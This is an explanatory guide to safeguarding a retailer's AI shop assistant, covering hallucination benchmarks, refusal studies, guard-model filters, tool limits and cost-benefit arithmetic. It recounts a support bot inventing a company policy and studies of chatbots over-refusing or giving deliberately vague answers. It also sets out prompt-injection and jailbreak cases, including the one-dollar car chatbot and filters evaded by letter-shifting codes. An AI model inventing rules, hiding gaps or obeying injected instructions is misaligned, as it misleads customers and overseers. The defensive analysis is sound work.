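Tests should include messy inputs too. The testing firm Resaro examined an application that summarises alerts for money-laundering investigators at financial institutions. Of its 400 test cases, 100 contained realistic faults such as missing values or contradictory numbers. The retailer could create dummy orders with no delivery date and check whether the assistant reports that the date is missing or makes one up.

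The remaining test uses questions the assistant should not answer. Some are plainly irrelevant, such as IMDA's example of whether parents should be responsible for their children's crimes. Questions just outside the assistant's job are more revealing. IMDA suggests asking a flight-booking application to book a hotel or cancel someone else's ticket.

The hardest questions sound ordinary but can't be answered from the application's documents. GovTech's free tool KnowOrNot builds questions from those documents, removes the relevant information piece by piece, and checks whether the model still tries to answer. The retailer could hide its page on assembly services and ask the assistant what assembly costs. If the assistant names a price, it will probably also invent answers to questions the retailer forgot to cover.

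### Choosing a model that admits what it doesn't know

An assistant's tendency to guess depends partly on its base model, so the choice of model is itself a safeguard. Current models differ widely in this tendency. Artificial Analysis, an independent AI testing firm, asks models difficult factual questions and reports a "hallucination rate". *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines this as wrong answers divided by all responses that were not correct, including wrong answers, partial answers and refusals. In effect, the rate measures how often a model guesses wrongly when it could have admitted that it didn't know.

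*OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) gives a rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum effort. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) gives 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

A rate of 59% doesn't mean that 59% of the model's answers are false, because the rate leaves out everything the model got right. The firm also publishes a net score, which rewards right answers, penalises wrong ones and ignores refusals. Combining these figures gives a rough picture of what each model does with 100 questions:

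| Model | Right | Wrong | Partial or no answer | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79 | about 12 | about 9 | about 57% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | about 65 | about 17 | about 17 | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58 | about 5 | about 37 | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48 | about 2 | about 50 | 4% |

Fable answers the most questions correctly, but when it lacks the answer, it gives a wrong one more than half the time. Argon is rarely wrong, but half the time it gives no full answer. Which is better depends on what happens after a reply of "I don't know". The retailer's assistant can pass the question to staff, which takes a few minutes, whereas a customer could lose a sofa because of a wrong answer. A wrong guess does less harm in an application that helps someone brainstorm names for a shop.

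The retailer shouldn't choose a model from this table alone. The benchmark tests recall of facts from training, and no model has learned this retailer's returns policy that way. A low rate also doesn't prove that a model is good, because a model can keep its rate down by declining most of the questions it can't answer, however few it can. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has one of the lowest rates, at 8%. Settings also affect the rate, which for Carbon is 11% at high effort but only 4% at medium. The best-scoring model may not be available either. Franzen (2026), in *Google unveils Gemini 4 Carbon, retaking the world's no. 1 spot*, reported in late October that Google was initially giving access to Carbon only to selected cybersecurity defenders.

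The benchmark is most useful for shortlisting models. The retailer can then connect two or three of them to its own documents, run the same three accuracy tests on each, and weigh the results against the cost of adding checks to a model that guesses more.

How the retailer scores those tests will affect which model scores highest. Artificial Analysis (2025) argued that tests which don't penalise wrong answers have encouraged models to guess. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses none, a guess can only raise the score. If a wrong answer loses one point, guessing raises the average score only when the model has more than a 50% chance of being right. If a wrong answer loses *k* points, a guess with probability *p* of being right gains *p* − *k*(1 − *p*) on average, which is positive only if *p* is greater than *k*/(*k* + 1). A retailer that wants the model to hand a refund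 question to staff when it is less than 90% confident should therefore deduct nine points for each wrong answer.

### When the assistant turns people away

Refusing too often is also a problem, and the wording of a refusal greatly affects how people react to it. In *Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025), 480 people in the United States rated pairs of questions and chatbot answers, giving 3,840 ratings in total. The questions were neutral, such as a request for classic jokes, but participants were given a motive to adopt for each one. For the jokes, the motive was either to collect them for a light-hearted book or to use them to offend people.

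The researchers compared five response styles. Full compliance answered the question. A direct refusal declined without giving a reason, an explained refusal gave one, and a redirection declined but offered information on a related topic. Partial compliance gave general information without usable detail. Participants rated each answer on scales from 1 to 7. The table shows the average rating for full compliance and how much the average for each other style differed from it.

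| Response style | Satisfaction | Willingness to use again | Frustration | Transparency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full compliance | 5.52 | 5.49 | 2.30 | 5.35 |
| Partial compliance | −1.41 | −1.21 | +1.11 | −0.94 |
| Explained refusal | −2.68 | −2.19 | +2.31 | −1.10 |
| Redirection | −2.74 | −2.25 | +2.27 | −1.77 |
| Direct refusal | −3.45 | −2.98 | +2.85 | −2.63 |

A direct refusal lowered satisfaction by about three and a half points. Partial compliance lowered it by 1.41 points, about 59% less, and the drop in willingness to use the chatbot again was smaller by the same proportion. Whether the answer matched participants' expectations mattered most. Their assigned motive made almost no difference to the overall ratings.

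Zheng and colleagues recommend partial compliance as a model for designing safeguards, but a deployer should be wary of copying it. They define it as an answer that appears cooperative but is deliberately vague or incomplete, with no acknowledgement of a refusal. Participants rated these answers at least as transparent as refusals that openly gave a reason, so they may not have minded or noticed what was missing. A shop's customer could easily misunderstand a refund if the answer hides its own gaps.

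The study didn't test an honest version of partial compliance, in which the chatbot answers what it can and says what it is leaving out. Redirection comes closest, and it scored much worse than partial compliance. But redirection offered something else in place of an answer, so an honest partial answer might do better. The retailer could try this, for example when a customer asks for compensation for a late sofa. The assistant could give the new delivery date, say that it can't decide on compensation, and pass the request to someone who can.

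The ratings also can't be used to measure safety, and a company that adjusted its safeguards to maximise satisfaction would gradually remove the ones that work. Participants preferred full compliance even when their assigned motive was malicious, and those with a malicious motive reacted worse to a refusal than those with a harmless motive. Even ratings of how ethically appropriate an answer was depended far more on how the chatbot had responded than on why the person was asking.

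There are other reasons for caution. Participants were role-playing, with no real parcel to find, and each exchange consisted of one question and one prewritten answer. People who say they would use a chatbot again also may not do so. The finding that a bare "I can't answer that" annoys people is probably reliable, since it held on every measure.

An assistant can hurt interaction quality by missing the point of a request as well as by refusing it. Commentator Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026) that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted, and that feedback on it has been mostly negative. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged that the company had more work to do to make its models "nice to work with". This is one commentator's reading of other people's reactions, but it is a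 good reason not to assume that the most capable model will make the best shop assistant.

The retailer can judge quality mainly by taking a few hundred real, ordinary requests, with personal details removed, and counting how many the assistant resolves, wrongly declines or passes to staff, and how long each takes. A request should count as resolved when the return label has arrived or the address has changed in the order system. Customer ratings are still worth collecting because they reveal rudeness and irritation that the order system doesn't record.

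### What embarrassing answers have cost

The chatbot that agreed to sell a Chevrolet Tahoe for one dollar, mentioned earlier, was on the website of a dealership in Watsonville, California, in December 2023. In a simple prompt injection, a user named Chris Bakke told it to agree with anything a customer said and to call every offer legally binding, and it did both. But the chatbot had no means of selling a car, so Bakke didn't get one. The known harm to the dealer was some ridicule and the loss of the chatbot, which it took down.

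In January 2024, Ashley Beauchamp asked the delivery firm DPD's chatbot for help with a missing parcel, but it could neither locate the parcel nor put him through to a person. So he started playing with it instead, and got it to swear and to write a poem about how useless it was. His screenshots spread widely. DPD blamed an error after a system update and switched off the AI part of the chat. A filter for swear words would have prevented the worst screenshots, but it would not have helped Beauchamp find his parcel or reach a person.

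In April 2025, users of the programming tool Cursor were being logged out when they switched computers. Some emailed the company and got a reply from "Sam", an AI support bot, saying that a new policy allowed only one device per subscription. The bot had invented the policy. Angry users shared the reply online, and some said they had cancelled. A co-founder apologised, and the company began labelling AI replies to support emails. Nobody had tricked the bot, and a test for embarrassing language would have missed the error because the reply contained nothing rude.

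There is little evidence of lasting damage. None of these companies has published an estimate of its losses. Two months after the invented policy, Cursor's maker, Anysphere, announced annualised revenue of more than $500 million and a valuation of $9.9 billion. The incident may still have done harm, because a company growing so quickly could lose many customers without any visible effect. These cases are also unusual because people heard about them. A shop whose assistant annoys its customers may lose more money than DPD did without ever appearing in the news.

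A moderate threshold is therefore reasonable for answers that only embarrass the company. Litmus, GovTech's testing tool, for example, sends government chatbots prompts meant to provoke unsafe, embarrassing or inappropriate answers, including on politics. By default, a chatbot passes if 95% of its responses are safe, on the reasoning that most users are harmless and no application can withstand every clever attack. But IMDA notes that a single failure needs investigating, whatever the overall score, if it involves harmful specialised advice or could mislead citizens.

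The retailer could use the same split. It might accept silly replies to 5% of deliberate provocations, since these mostly harm the retailer itself. For invented rules like Cursor's, it should use the much stricter threshold it set for accuracy, because those harm customers first.

### Where brand and customers' interests part

Protecting the brand usually helps customers, since neither side wants an abusive or inaccurate assistant. Their interests conflict on subjects the company would rather not discuss. Suppose a parent asks whether one of the retailer's wardrobes has ever fallen on a child. The safest reply for the brand is that the assistant can't comment on accidents, and a tester looking for embarrassing answers would pass it. But the parent needs to know how to fix the wardrobe to the wall and whether it has been recalled, and may not ask again.

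More ordinary questions can cause the same problem. A ban on mentioning competitors could stop the assistant from telling a customer whether a mattress fits another shop's bed frame. A rule against discussing complaints could keep people from learning how to make one. Filters that block whole topics make this more likely because they can't easily distinguish a customer with a problem from a prankster who wants an embarrassing screenshot.

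The two interests can also conflict over tone. A marketing team may want the assistant to sound warm and confident. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, flattery was the tactic most closely associated with successful persuasion. *Is That Clear?* cites research showing that users rely less on an answer when the model expresses uncertainty in the first person, as in "I'm not sure". Customers need to hear this when the assistant is guessing at a returns rule, even though it would sound weak in an advertisement.

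The retailer can find most of these conflicts before launch. For each subject that the marketing team wants the assistant to avoid, staff should write several test messages that a customer with a genuine reason to ask might send. The assistant passes if it answers the question or puts the customer in touch with someone who can. If it fails because it followed a brand rule, the retailer should relax that rule, especially where someone could get hurt.

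## Choosing a safeguard for each risk

Suppose the retailer's assistant fails four of its tests. It invents returns rules, sometimes says that a tall wardrobe doesn't need to be fixed to the wall, pays refunds to staff posing as dishonest customers, and rejects too many valid requests written in broken English. Microsoft's default content filters would fix none of these failures, because they don't address their causes.

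The options below run roughly from the cheapest to the most disruptive for customers and staff. Disclosure and monitoring come last because they accompany any other option the retailer chooses.

### Making the product do less

The simplest safeguard is to remove the feature that causes the risk. If the assistant filled in a refund form for staff instead of paying refunds itself, nobody could talk it into paying one. For the wardrobe question, it could show the manufacturer's fixing instructions word for word instead of composing an answer. Removing features works against misuse, data leakage and harmful advice, and it needs little engineering, but it makes the product less useful. If the retailer has cut too much, customers will keep asking for the missing feature or ring the shop instead.

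A milder option is to keep the features but refuse requests outside the assistant's job. The retailer can list either what the assistant may do (an allowlist) or what it must refuse (a blocklist). *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) compared the two for a filter that Uber runs on its customer-facing assistants. The test set has 2,180 messages, mostly synthetic, including both user requests and assistant replies. They were written for four imaginary assistants that handle office work, team chat, banking and travel.

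| What the filter had to go on | Attacks caught | Off-topic messages caught | Legitimate messages wrongly blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| A general description of the assistant | 92.6% | 57.3% | 3.7% |
| A blocklist | 87.2% | 14.5% | 8.7% |
| An allowlist | 96.8% | 83.3% | 3.7% |
| The allowlist, revised after a study of its errors | 97.0% | 93.5% | 3.6% |
| The revised allowlist and a blocklist | 99.2% | 96.8% | 8.2% |

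The blocklist did badly on off-topic messages because nobody can list everything that a travel assistant shouldn't discuss. Using both lists together caught slightly more than the allowlist alone but more than doubled the wrongful blocks. The comparison somewhat favours allowlists, because the researchers used the same allowlist to decide which messages were legitimate, while real customers will also ask reasonable things that aren't on any list.

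The filter also blocked 92% of messages that combined a legitimate request with an off-topic or hostile one. Blocking the whole message suits a banking assistant under attack, but a shop's assistant should still tell a customer where their sofa is, even if the customer also asks for a carpet cleaner recommendation.

### Trying another base model

Changing the base model can reduce invented facts, harmful answers and needless refusals at once, because models differ in all three. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* recommends testing first, meeting the accuracy target with the best models available, and then trying smaller ones to save money and time. A retailer that starts with the cheapest model may spend weeks building safeguards against errors that a better model wouldn't make.

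The new model may cost more per message or answer more slowly. The retailer also has to repeat every test and may have to rewrite its instructions. Microsoft suggests different wording about disability for different models. Its suggestions for Grok 4 require a disclaimer when users seek a mental health diagnosis, while those for GPT-5 don't mention one. It is therefore best to choose a model before tuning anything else. If the new model is a poor choice, it will usually fail a test that the old one passed.

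### Writing and testing the system prompt

A system prompt can address all six concerns to some extent, and changing it takes minutes. Microsoft divides a typical system prompt into the assistant's role and task, audience and tone, limits, safety rules, and the tools and sources it may use.

Microsoft mainly advises adding one component at a time and testing after each. If the retailer adds six rules at once and the assistant starts refusing ordinary requests, nobody will know which rule to change. Instructions should not conflict. For example, "be comprehensive" and "be brief" conflict unless the prompt gives one priority. Instructions should also specify what the model should do when it can't comply. "Don't guess at returns rules" doesn't specify what to answer instead, so the prompt should also instruct the model to say when a rule isn't in its sources and offer to fetch a colleague.

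Microsoft suggests three tests after each change, which the retailer might run like this:

- **Benign.** A customer asks how to return a lamp. The assistant should simply help.
- **Boundary.** A customer missed the returns deadline because of a hospital stay and asks whether anyone can make an exception. The request comes close to the limit without crossing it, so the assistant should pass it to staff.
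- **Adversarial.** Someone claims to be the store manager and orders the assistant to ignore the deadline. It should not obey.

How a prompt fails often suggests how to fix it. If the assistant refuses too much, Microsoft advises removing rules that don't apply and stating what help is allowed. If its answers vary from one run to the next, the instructions probably conflict or lack clear priorities. If it invents facts when it should rely on documents, the prompt needs a rule for what to do when information is missing.

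Microsoft also admits that hostile users can bypass or weaken the instructions, that strict wording makes the assistant less useful, and that the prompt needs retesting whenever the model, tools or uses change. A line such as "never refund more than €50" will usually work, but it doesn't enforce the limit, so the retailer shouldn't rely on it to protect money.

### How a filter judges a message

Many filters are language models, known as guard models. Older ones learned a fixed set of categories, such as hate and violence, during training. Newer ones can apply rules that the deployer writes in ordinary language. *ADAGUARD* (Kazemi Rad, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes one from the bank Capital One. The model receives a user's message with a list of policies, and gives a verdict of "violation" or "compliance" for each policy. It can write out its reasoning before each verdict. The deployer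 can change a policy without retraining the model.

Other filters return a score, and the deployer chooses the threshold for blocking. In an example from 2023, OpenAI had a model score each answer from 1 to 5 for unwanted advice and blocked anything at 3 or above. A threshold of 2 would have blocked more bad answers but also more good ones. OpenAI recommends setting the threshold by running the filter on labelled examples and counting the bad answers it misses and the good ones it blocks.

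Input filters work best against openly malicious requests, which they can stop before the main model does anything. Output filters can also catch a harmful reply to an innocent question. The retailer could give an output filter a policy against telling customers that tall furniture is safe without being fixed to a wall. A separate check could remove card numbers or addresses. Neither kind of filter does much against a polite lie about a refund.

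Output filters are hard to use with assistants that show their answers word by word. The customer must either wait while the filter checks the whole answer or risk reading something harmful before the filter reacts. A partial solution is to check the text as the model writes it. *PGuard* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents a filter that does this. Of the unsafe answers it detected, it flagged 86% within the first tenth of their length.

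A guard model shares many of the main model's weaknesses. OpenAI warns that one prompt injection may fool both, and that long conversations make models easier to manipulate. Some of its customers therefore had their filters read only the latest message. That would be a mistake for the retailer's crisis check, which depends on earlier messages. Microsoft says that custom categories in its filter currently work well only in English, which is a problem for a shop that also sells in France.

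### How often filters are wrong

*TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 guard models on 1,993 prompts in English and Chinese. The unsafe prompts cover nine kinds of risk, and many are disguised with known attack techniques. The safe prompts come from real conversations with a chatbot. Unsafe prompts make up 57% of the set, a far higher share than any shop would receive. Three LLMs supplied most of the safety labels by majority vote, so some labels may be wrong.

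The guard models made such different errors that knowing a product has one is little help in predicting which errors to expect. PolyGuard-8B, from Carnegie Mellon University and the research institute Ai2, had one of the best balances on prompts, missing 9.6% of the unsafe ones and wrongly blocking 9.1% of the safe ones. Google's ShieldGemma models wrongly blocked far more than they missed, while Meta's Llama Guard 4 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard missed far more than they wrongly blocked. Answers were harder than prompts for most models to judge. The best-balanced model on answers, Alibaba's YuFeng-XGuard-8B, missed 10.6% of the unsafe ones and wrongly blocked 14.8% of the safe ones.

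Attackers can also hide a request in a simple code, such as one that shifts each letter along the alphabet. On such prompts, PolyGuard-8B's F1 score fell from 91% to 5%, and none of the 18 models scored above 55%. A furniture shop can block such messages with a simple rule, because its customers don't write in code.

The share of ordinary messages that a filter stops depends heavily on which messages count as ordinary. The six text variants of PGuard stopped between 3.7% and 5.1% of harmless queries on average, but that average combines two very different sets:

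| Test messages | Share that PGuard's variants stopped |
|---|---|
| Alpaca, a set of plain instructions for training models | 0.2–0.6% |
| WildChat, real conversations between people and a chatbot | 7.0–9.6% |
| Safe prompts chosen because they look dangerous (average of two sets) | 6.1–16.1% |

Lin and colleagues treat all the WildChat messages as benign, but real users sometimes ask for harmful things, so a few of those blocks may have been right. Even so, a deployer that saw only the Alpaca result would badly underestimate how often benign messages are blocked. The retailer's customers write about fewer subjects than WildChat's users but just as messily, so the retailer should measure the rate on their messages.

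### What a fast filter gives up

Uber wanted 90% of filter calls to finish within 100 milliseconds, because the filter has to approve each request before the assistant starts and each answer before the user sees it. Models called through OpenAI's and Anthropic's APIs could not consistently meet that limit, so Pal and colleagues compared models that Uber could run on its own machines, testing them on legitimate, off-topic and hostile queries for one representative Uber assistant.

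| Model | Median delay | Legitimate queries approved | Off-topic queries let through | Attacks let through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 81 ms | 49–67% | 5% | 11% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 168 ms | 77–84% | 0.5% | 12% |
| Qwen3-8B | 170 ms | 85–93% | 0% | 7% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B (chosen) | 95 ms | 99–100% | 5% | 15% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 150 ms | 96–99% | 1% | 7% |

The model Uber chose let through the largest share of attacks. Uber picked it because the only faster model blocked at least a third of legitimate queries, and the others were too slow. Uber reports that in production the filter wrongly blocks less than 1% and wrongly allows less than 2%. For an assistant that can pay out money, the retailer might prefer Qwen3-VL-30B, which let through about half as many attacks. Customers who already wait a few seconds for an answer are unlikely to notice the extra 55 milliseconds.

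Uber's filter is fast partly because its verdict is a single token (roughly a word) and because it reuses earlier processing of its standing instructions, which make up about 93% of its input. Filters that write out their reasoning are much slower. On four high-end chips, one version of Capital One's filter took 2.6 seconds per message without reasoning and 11.6 seconds with it, while its average F1 rose only from 89.3% to 89.7%. When Kazemi Rad and colleagues let the model reason only about policies it judged difficult, it took 7.5 seconds and its average F1 was 90.3%.

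Guard models' explanations are useful to auditors, but staff can't rely on them to identify the offending words. Wu and colleagues compared the passages the models cited with those in the reference labels and found little overlap, with a best score of about 15%.

Running a second large model can also raise the cost of serving each request, by up to 2.7 times in tests by Lin and colleagues. PGuard avoids most of this cost by using the main model's internal signals as it runs, which slowed output by less than 3%. But PGuard must be trained separately for each base model, and it needs access to those signals, so a company that accesses a provider's model over the internet can't add it.

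A common way to save time is to run the filter alongside the main model and show the answer only if it passes. This is safe for text, which the application can discard, but not for actions such as paying a refund, which the assistant might complete before the filter flags a problem. OpenAI advises using a check that finishes before the next step starts when that step is expensive or has side effects.

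### Checking answers against sources

To stop the assistant from inventing returns rules, the retailer can run the grounding test described earlier on each draft answer before sending it. If the draft fails, the application can generate a new one or pass the question to staff. A cheaper option is to put the grounding requirement in the system prompt. Microsoft's template instructs the model to use only the supplied documents for facts and to say so when they don't contain the answer.

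Source checks mainly protect user trust, and they reduce the legal risk of misinforming customers. Each check adds a model call and some delay. A check that is too strict will reject "two weeks" because the page says "14 days", and one that is too lenient will accept an answer that cites the right page but omits the exception for made-to-order sofas. Source checks also won't detect an outdated page, which tends to show up as repeated complaints about the same wrong rule.

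The retailer can avoid the problem for simple facts, such as a delivery date or refund amount, by having the application copy them directly from the order system into the reply instead of letting the model write them.

### Limiting what the tools can do

Limits built into a tool apply whatever the model writes. The order lookup should take the customer's identity from the sign-in, not from the chat, so that a stranger can't get a customer's address by persuading the model. The refund tool should reject any payment that would take an order's total refunds over the cap, and it should limit the number of refunds per account.

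Text from outside sources needs limits too, and OpenAI's *Safety in building agents* advises developers to extract only specific fields from it. For example, the assistant might receive only "delivered", "delayed" or "lost" from a courier's note, which leaves little room for a hidden instruction. OpenAI says this greatly reduces the risk but doesn't fully remove it. Microsoft also sells controls that check an agent's tool calls against written policies.

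These measures protect against misuse and data leakage better than any chat filter. They take engineering work, and some honest customers will have to wait for staff. Signs of trouble include repeated rejected calls, a cluster of refunds just under the cap, or money lost through a route with no limit, such as discount codes.

### Why a refund cap can be exact and a ban on bad advice cannot

The payment system can enforce a €50 refund cap without error, because it only has to add up the refunds on an order and compare the total with €50. No filter can catch harmful advice with the same certainty. In *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) work out mathematically which rules can be enforced perfectly.

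An exact filter blocks every forbidden output and passes every permitted one. If a model can produce any string of text, an exact filter exists if and only if an algorithm can decide, for every possible text, whether it breaks the policy. If such an algorithm exists, it can serve as the filter. Conversely, suppose an exact filter exists. To check whether a particular text is forbidden, a program can search through prompts and the model's random choices until it finds a combination that produces the text. The search must eventually succeed because the model can produce any text. The program then runs the filter on the prompt and the text. This procedure decides the policy for every text, so if no algorithm can do that, no exact filter exists.

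Some precise policies, such as "never output a program that deletes the user's files", are undecidable in this sense. A program might run a long calculation and delete the files only if the calculation finishes. Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can tell, for every program, whether it will finish. Any filter for this policy will therefore misjudge infinitely many texts, and a filter that catches every violation will block infinitely many texts that comply.

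The theorem leaves open how well filters work in practice. "Infinitely many" refers to possible texts, nearly all of which nobody will ever write, and Amer and colleagues state that their result sets no minimum average error in practice. The theorem also doesn't apply to a model with a maximum answer length, because the forbidden answers then form a finite list. An exact filter for that list exists in principle, though nobody may know how to build it. Even a low average error gives limited protection against attackers, because they look for the texts that the filter gets wrong.

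The rule "Never give harmful advice" fails at an earlier stage because nobody has specified which answers it forbids. Whether advice about a wardrobe causes harm depends on the wall, the floor and who lives in the house. Amer and colleagues prove that a policy against messages leading to harmful actions is undecidable, but only for an imaginary reader who carries out any instructions perfectly, and they say this is not a theorem about people. They recommend writing such a rule as a tolerated error rate for a stated kind of use and a stated attacker. The retailer could require that no answer in its wardrobe tests omits the wall fixing, and that at most one in 1,000 answers to ordinary furniture questions omits a safety step.

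The researchers prove a more encouraging result for actions. A system can exactly enforce a rule if the rule names the forbidden actions and the system can monitor and stop every action. The cap meets these conditions if all refunds pass through the payment system. But an exactly enforced rule can still be a bad one. Under the cap, a fraudulent claim for €40 is paid and an honest one for €60 is held up.

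### Asking a person to approve

The assistant can prepare refunds above the cap and wait for an employee to approve them. OpenAI recommends this kind of pause before side effects such as cancellations and edits. Human approval suits decisions that are costly, hard to reverse or legally sensitive, and an employee can catch a polite lie that no filter would recognise. But it is slow and expensive. At three minutes each, reviewing 200 refunds a day would take ten hours of staff time.

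Approval can become a formality. Amer and colleagues argue that reviewers need enough information, time and authority to question or refuse what they are approving. An employee who sees only the assistant's summary will tend to repeat its mistakes, so the screen should also show the order record and the customer's own words. If staff approve almost everything within seconds, approval has probably stopped working as a check. The retailer can test this by occasionally adding a dummy refund request that staff should refuse.

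### Telling customers and letting them object

A notice can tell customers that they are dealing with AI, what the AI can't decide, and how to reach a person. It is easy to add and meets some legal duties, but it doesn't correct wrong answers, and general warnings do little to make people check the answers they get. A "report this answer" button lets customers report errors that the tests missed.

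The retailer also needs to give customers a way to contest a blocked message. Amer and colleagues recommend letting people contest refusals as well as answers, because withholding information can also cause harm. A block message should therefore include a link for contacting a member of staff. The main drawback is that somebody has to read the reports. Few reports may mean that the assistant works well, that customers can't find the report button, or that they don't know what the assistant left out.

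### Watching what happens after release

Monitoring can find failures in any of the six concerns, but usually after someone has already encountered them. Uber first runs a new policy in "shadow mode", where the filter records its decisions on real traffic but doesn't block anyone. If the results are good, Uber enforces the policy for a limited share of traffic before relying on it fully, and keeps the previous version ready.

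The share of messages a filter blocks doesn't show how often it is wrong. A rise from 2% to 4% could mean that more people are attacking the assistant or that the filter has started blocking honest customers. To find out which, Uber has a stronger model judge samples without seeing the filter's decision. People then review the cases where the two disagree and some where they agree. Uber also keeps the examples that prompt a change separate from those it uses to test the change, so that a filter can't pass just by fitting cases staff have already studied.

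A small shop could have an employee read 50 blocked and 50 passed conversations each week and compare them with the payment records. These samples need deletion dates like any other log. If the shop keeps hearing about failures first from customers or journalists, its monitoring isn't working.

| Safeguard | Concerns it mainly answers | Main cost | How its failure shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrower product | Misuse, harmful content | A less useful product | Customers keep asking for what is missing |
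| Another base model | Harmful content, user trust, interaction quality | Price, delay and repeated tests | Tests that used to pass now fail |
| System prompt | All six, none reliably | Staff time for testing | Inconsistent answers, needless refusals, successful attacks |
| Input filter | Misuse, harmful content | Delay and wrongful blocks | Honest customers blocked, disguised attacks let through |
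| Output filter | Harmful content, brand, data leakage | Delay before the customer can read the answer | Good answers withheld, bad ones sent |
| Source check | User trust, legal compliance | Another model call and upkeep of documents | Repeated complaints about one wrong rule |
| Tool limits | Misuse, data leakage | Engineering work and some delayed requests | Payments just under a cap or by another route |
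| Human approval | Misuse, legal compliance | Wages and waiting | Staff approve nearly everything in seconds |
| Disclosure and reporting | User trust, legal compliance | Staff time to read reports | Few reports despite known errors |
| Monitoring | All six, after the event | Staff time and stored personal data | Outsiders find problems first |

The retailer would probably start with a source check for invented rules, fixed wording for the wardrobe question, and limits in the payment system for refund fraud. The fourth failure, bias against broken English, is harder to address because a filter checks only one case at a time. The retailer could ask every customer to choose a reason for the return from a menu and attach a photograph, so the decision depends less on how well they write. It should then repeat the parity test, since the menu may help fluent customers more than the people it was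 meant for.

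## Deciding whether a safeguard is worth its errors

A source check on the retailer's assistant would stop some invented returns rules from reaching customers. It would also hold back some correct answers, and each check costs a little to run. Six quantities decide whether such a filter is worth adding:

- *p* is the share of messages that would lead to harm under the protection the application already has.
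- *t* is the share of those messages that the filter catches.
- *f* is the wrongful-block rate, the share of good messages that the filter stops.
- *H* is the average cost of one harm.
- *B* is the average cost of one wrongful block.
- *K* is the running cost of the filter per message.

Averaged over all messages, the filter prevents harm worth *p* × *t* × *H* per message. Its wrongful blocks cost (1 − *p*) × *f* × *B*, and running it costs *K*. The deployer should add it if

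*p* × *t* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *f* × *B* + *K*

*H* and *B* should include what customers and outsiders lose. A company that counts only its own losses will set *H* too low. For example, a customer stuck with an unwanted sofa costs the retailer nothing until they complain.

The rule works better for ordinary errors than for deliberate attacks. People who find a way past a filter will use it more often, which raises *p* and lowers *t* after the deployer has measured them.

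### The retailer's numbers

All the inputs here are assumptions. The assistant sends a million messages a month, and 0.1% of them (*p*) would mislead a customer about returns. The source check catches 90% of these misleading messages and wrongly blocks 4% of good ones. These rates are close to those of PGuard and Uber's allowlist filter in tests.

The filter then catches 900 of the 1,000 harmful messages. It also blocks 39,960 of the 999,000 good ones, or about 44 for each harmful one it catches. If an employee spends three minutes on each blocked message, that takes about 2,000 hours a month, or roughly a dozen full-time staff. If the wrongful blocks fall at random, a customer who needs ten answers has about a one in three chance of at least one wrongful block.

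Three minutes of staff time at €20 an hour costs €1, so *B* is €1. If each check costs €0.002, the filter costs €41,960 a month in total. The filter is worth that only if the 900 harms it prevents would cost more than about €47 each on average. An invented rule about a sofa probably costs more than that and one about a lamp probably costs less, so the decision is close.

If the filter wrongly blocked only 0.3% of good messages, it would block 2,997 of them, or about 3.3 for each harmful message caught. The monthly cost would fall to €4,997 and the break-even value of *H* to about €5.55, making the filter easy to justify. Catching every harmful message while still wrongly blocking 4% of good ones would only lower the break-even value from €47 to €42. The retailer should therefore look first for a filter that wrongly blocks fewer good messages, and only then for one that catches more harmful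 ones.

### How the answer changes when harm is rare

The table changes only the assumptions *p* and *f*. The break-even columns show how much an average harm must cost for the filter to be worthwhile.

| Share of messages that lead to harm | Harms caught per million messages | Wrongful blocks per harm caught, *f* = 4% | Break-even *H*, *f* = 4% | Wrongful blocks per harm caught, *f* = 0.3% | Break-even *H*, *f* = 0.3% |
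|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,000 | 4.4 | €4.62 | 0.3 | €0.55 |
| 0.1% | 900 | 44 | €47 | 3.3 | €5.55 |
| 0.01% | 90 | 444 | €467 | 33 | €56 |
| 0.001% | 9 | 4,444 | €4,667 | 333 | €556 |

When harm becomes ten times rarer, the break-even rises about tenfold, because the filter still blocks nearly as many good messages. OpenAI compares this to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. It estimates that 0.01% of messages, also one in 10,000, show possible signs of psychosis or mania.

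A crisis check can still be worth having at that rate if it only adds a helpline number to the answer instead of blocking it. A false alarm then puzzles the customer for a moment, so *B* is close to zero.

Developers can easily get *p* wrong by taking it from a test set. In the TRACE test of guard models, 57% of the prompts were unsafe. At that share, the retailer's 4% filter would look excellent, because it would wrongly block only about one good message for every 30 harms it caught. Developers can measure *t* and *f* on labelled test sets, but they have to estimate *p* from a sample of real conversations.

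The value of *p* also depends on what counts as harm. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) counts models' failures under three increasingly broad definitions: harmful answers only, those plus other answers that should have been refusals, and all of those plus gibberish. The comparison between models changed with the definition. For the retailer, counting every answer that states a wrong returns rule will give a higher *p* than counting only those that cost the customer money, and only the second count fits an *H* measured in money.

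### Putting a price on harm

*B* is fairly easy to estimate from staff time and the number of blocked customers who give up. *H* can vary enormously even for one kind of failure. Air Canada had to pay about C$650 in damages for a false statement by its chatbot. Wolf River Electric, a solar company, is suing Google for at least $110 million over statements about it in Google's AI search results, a case cited in The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies*.

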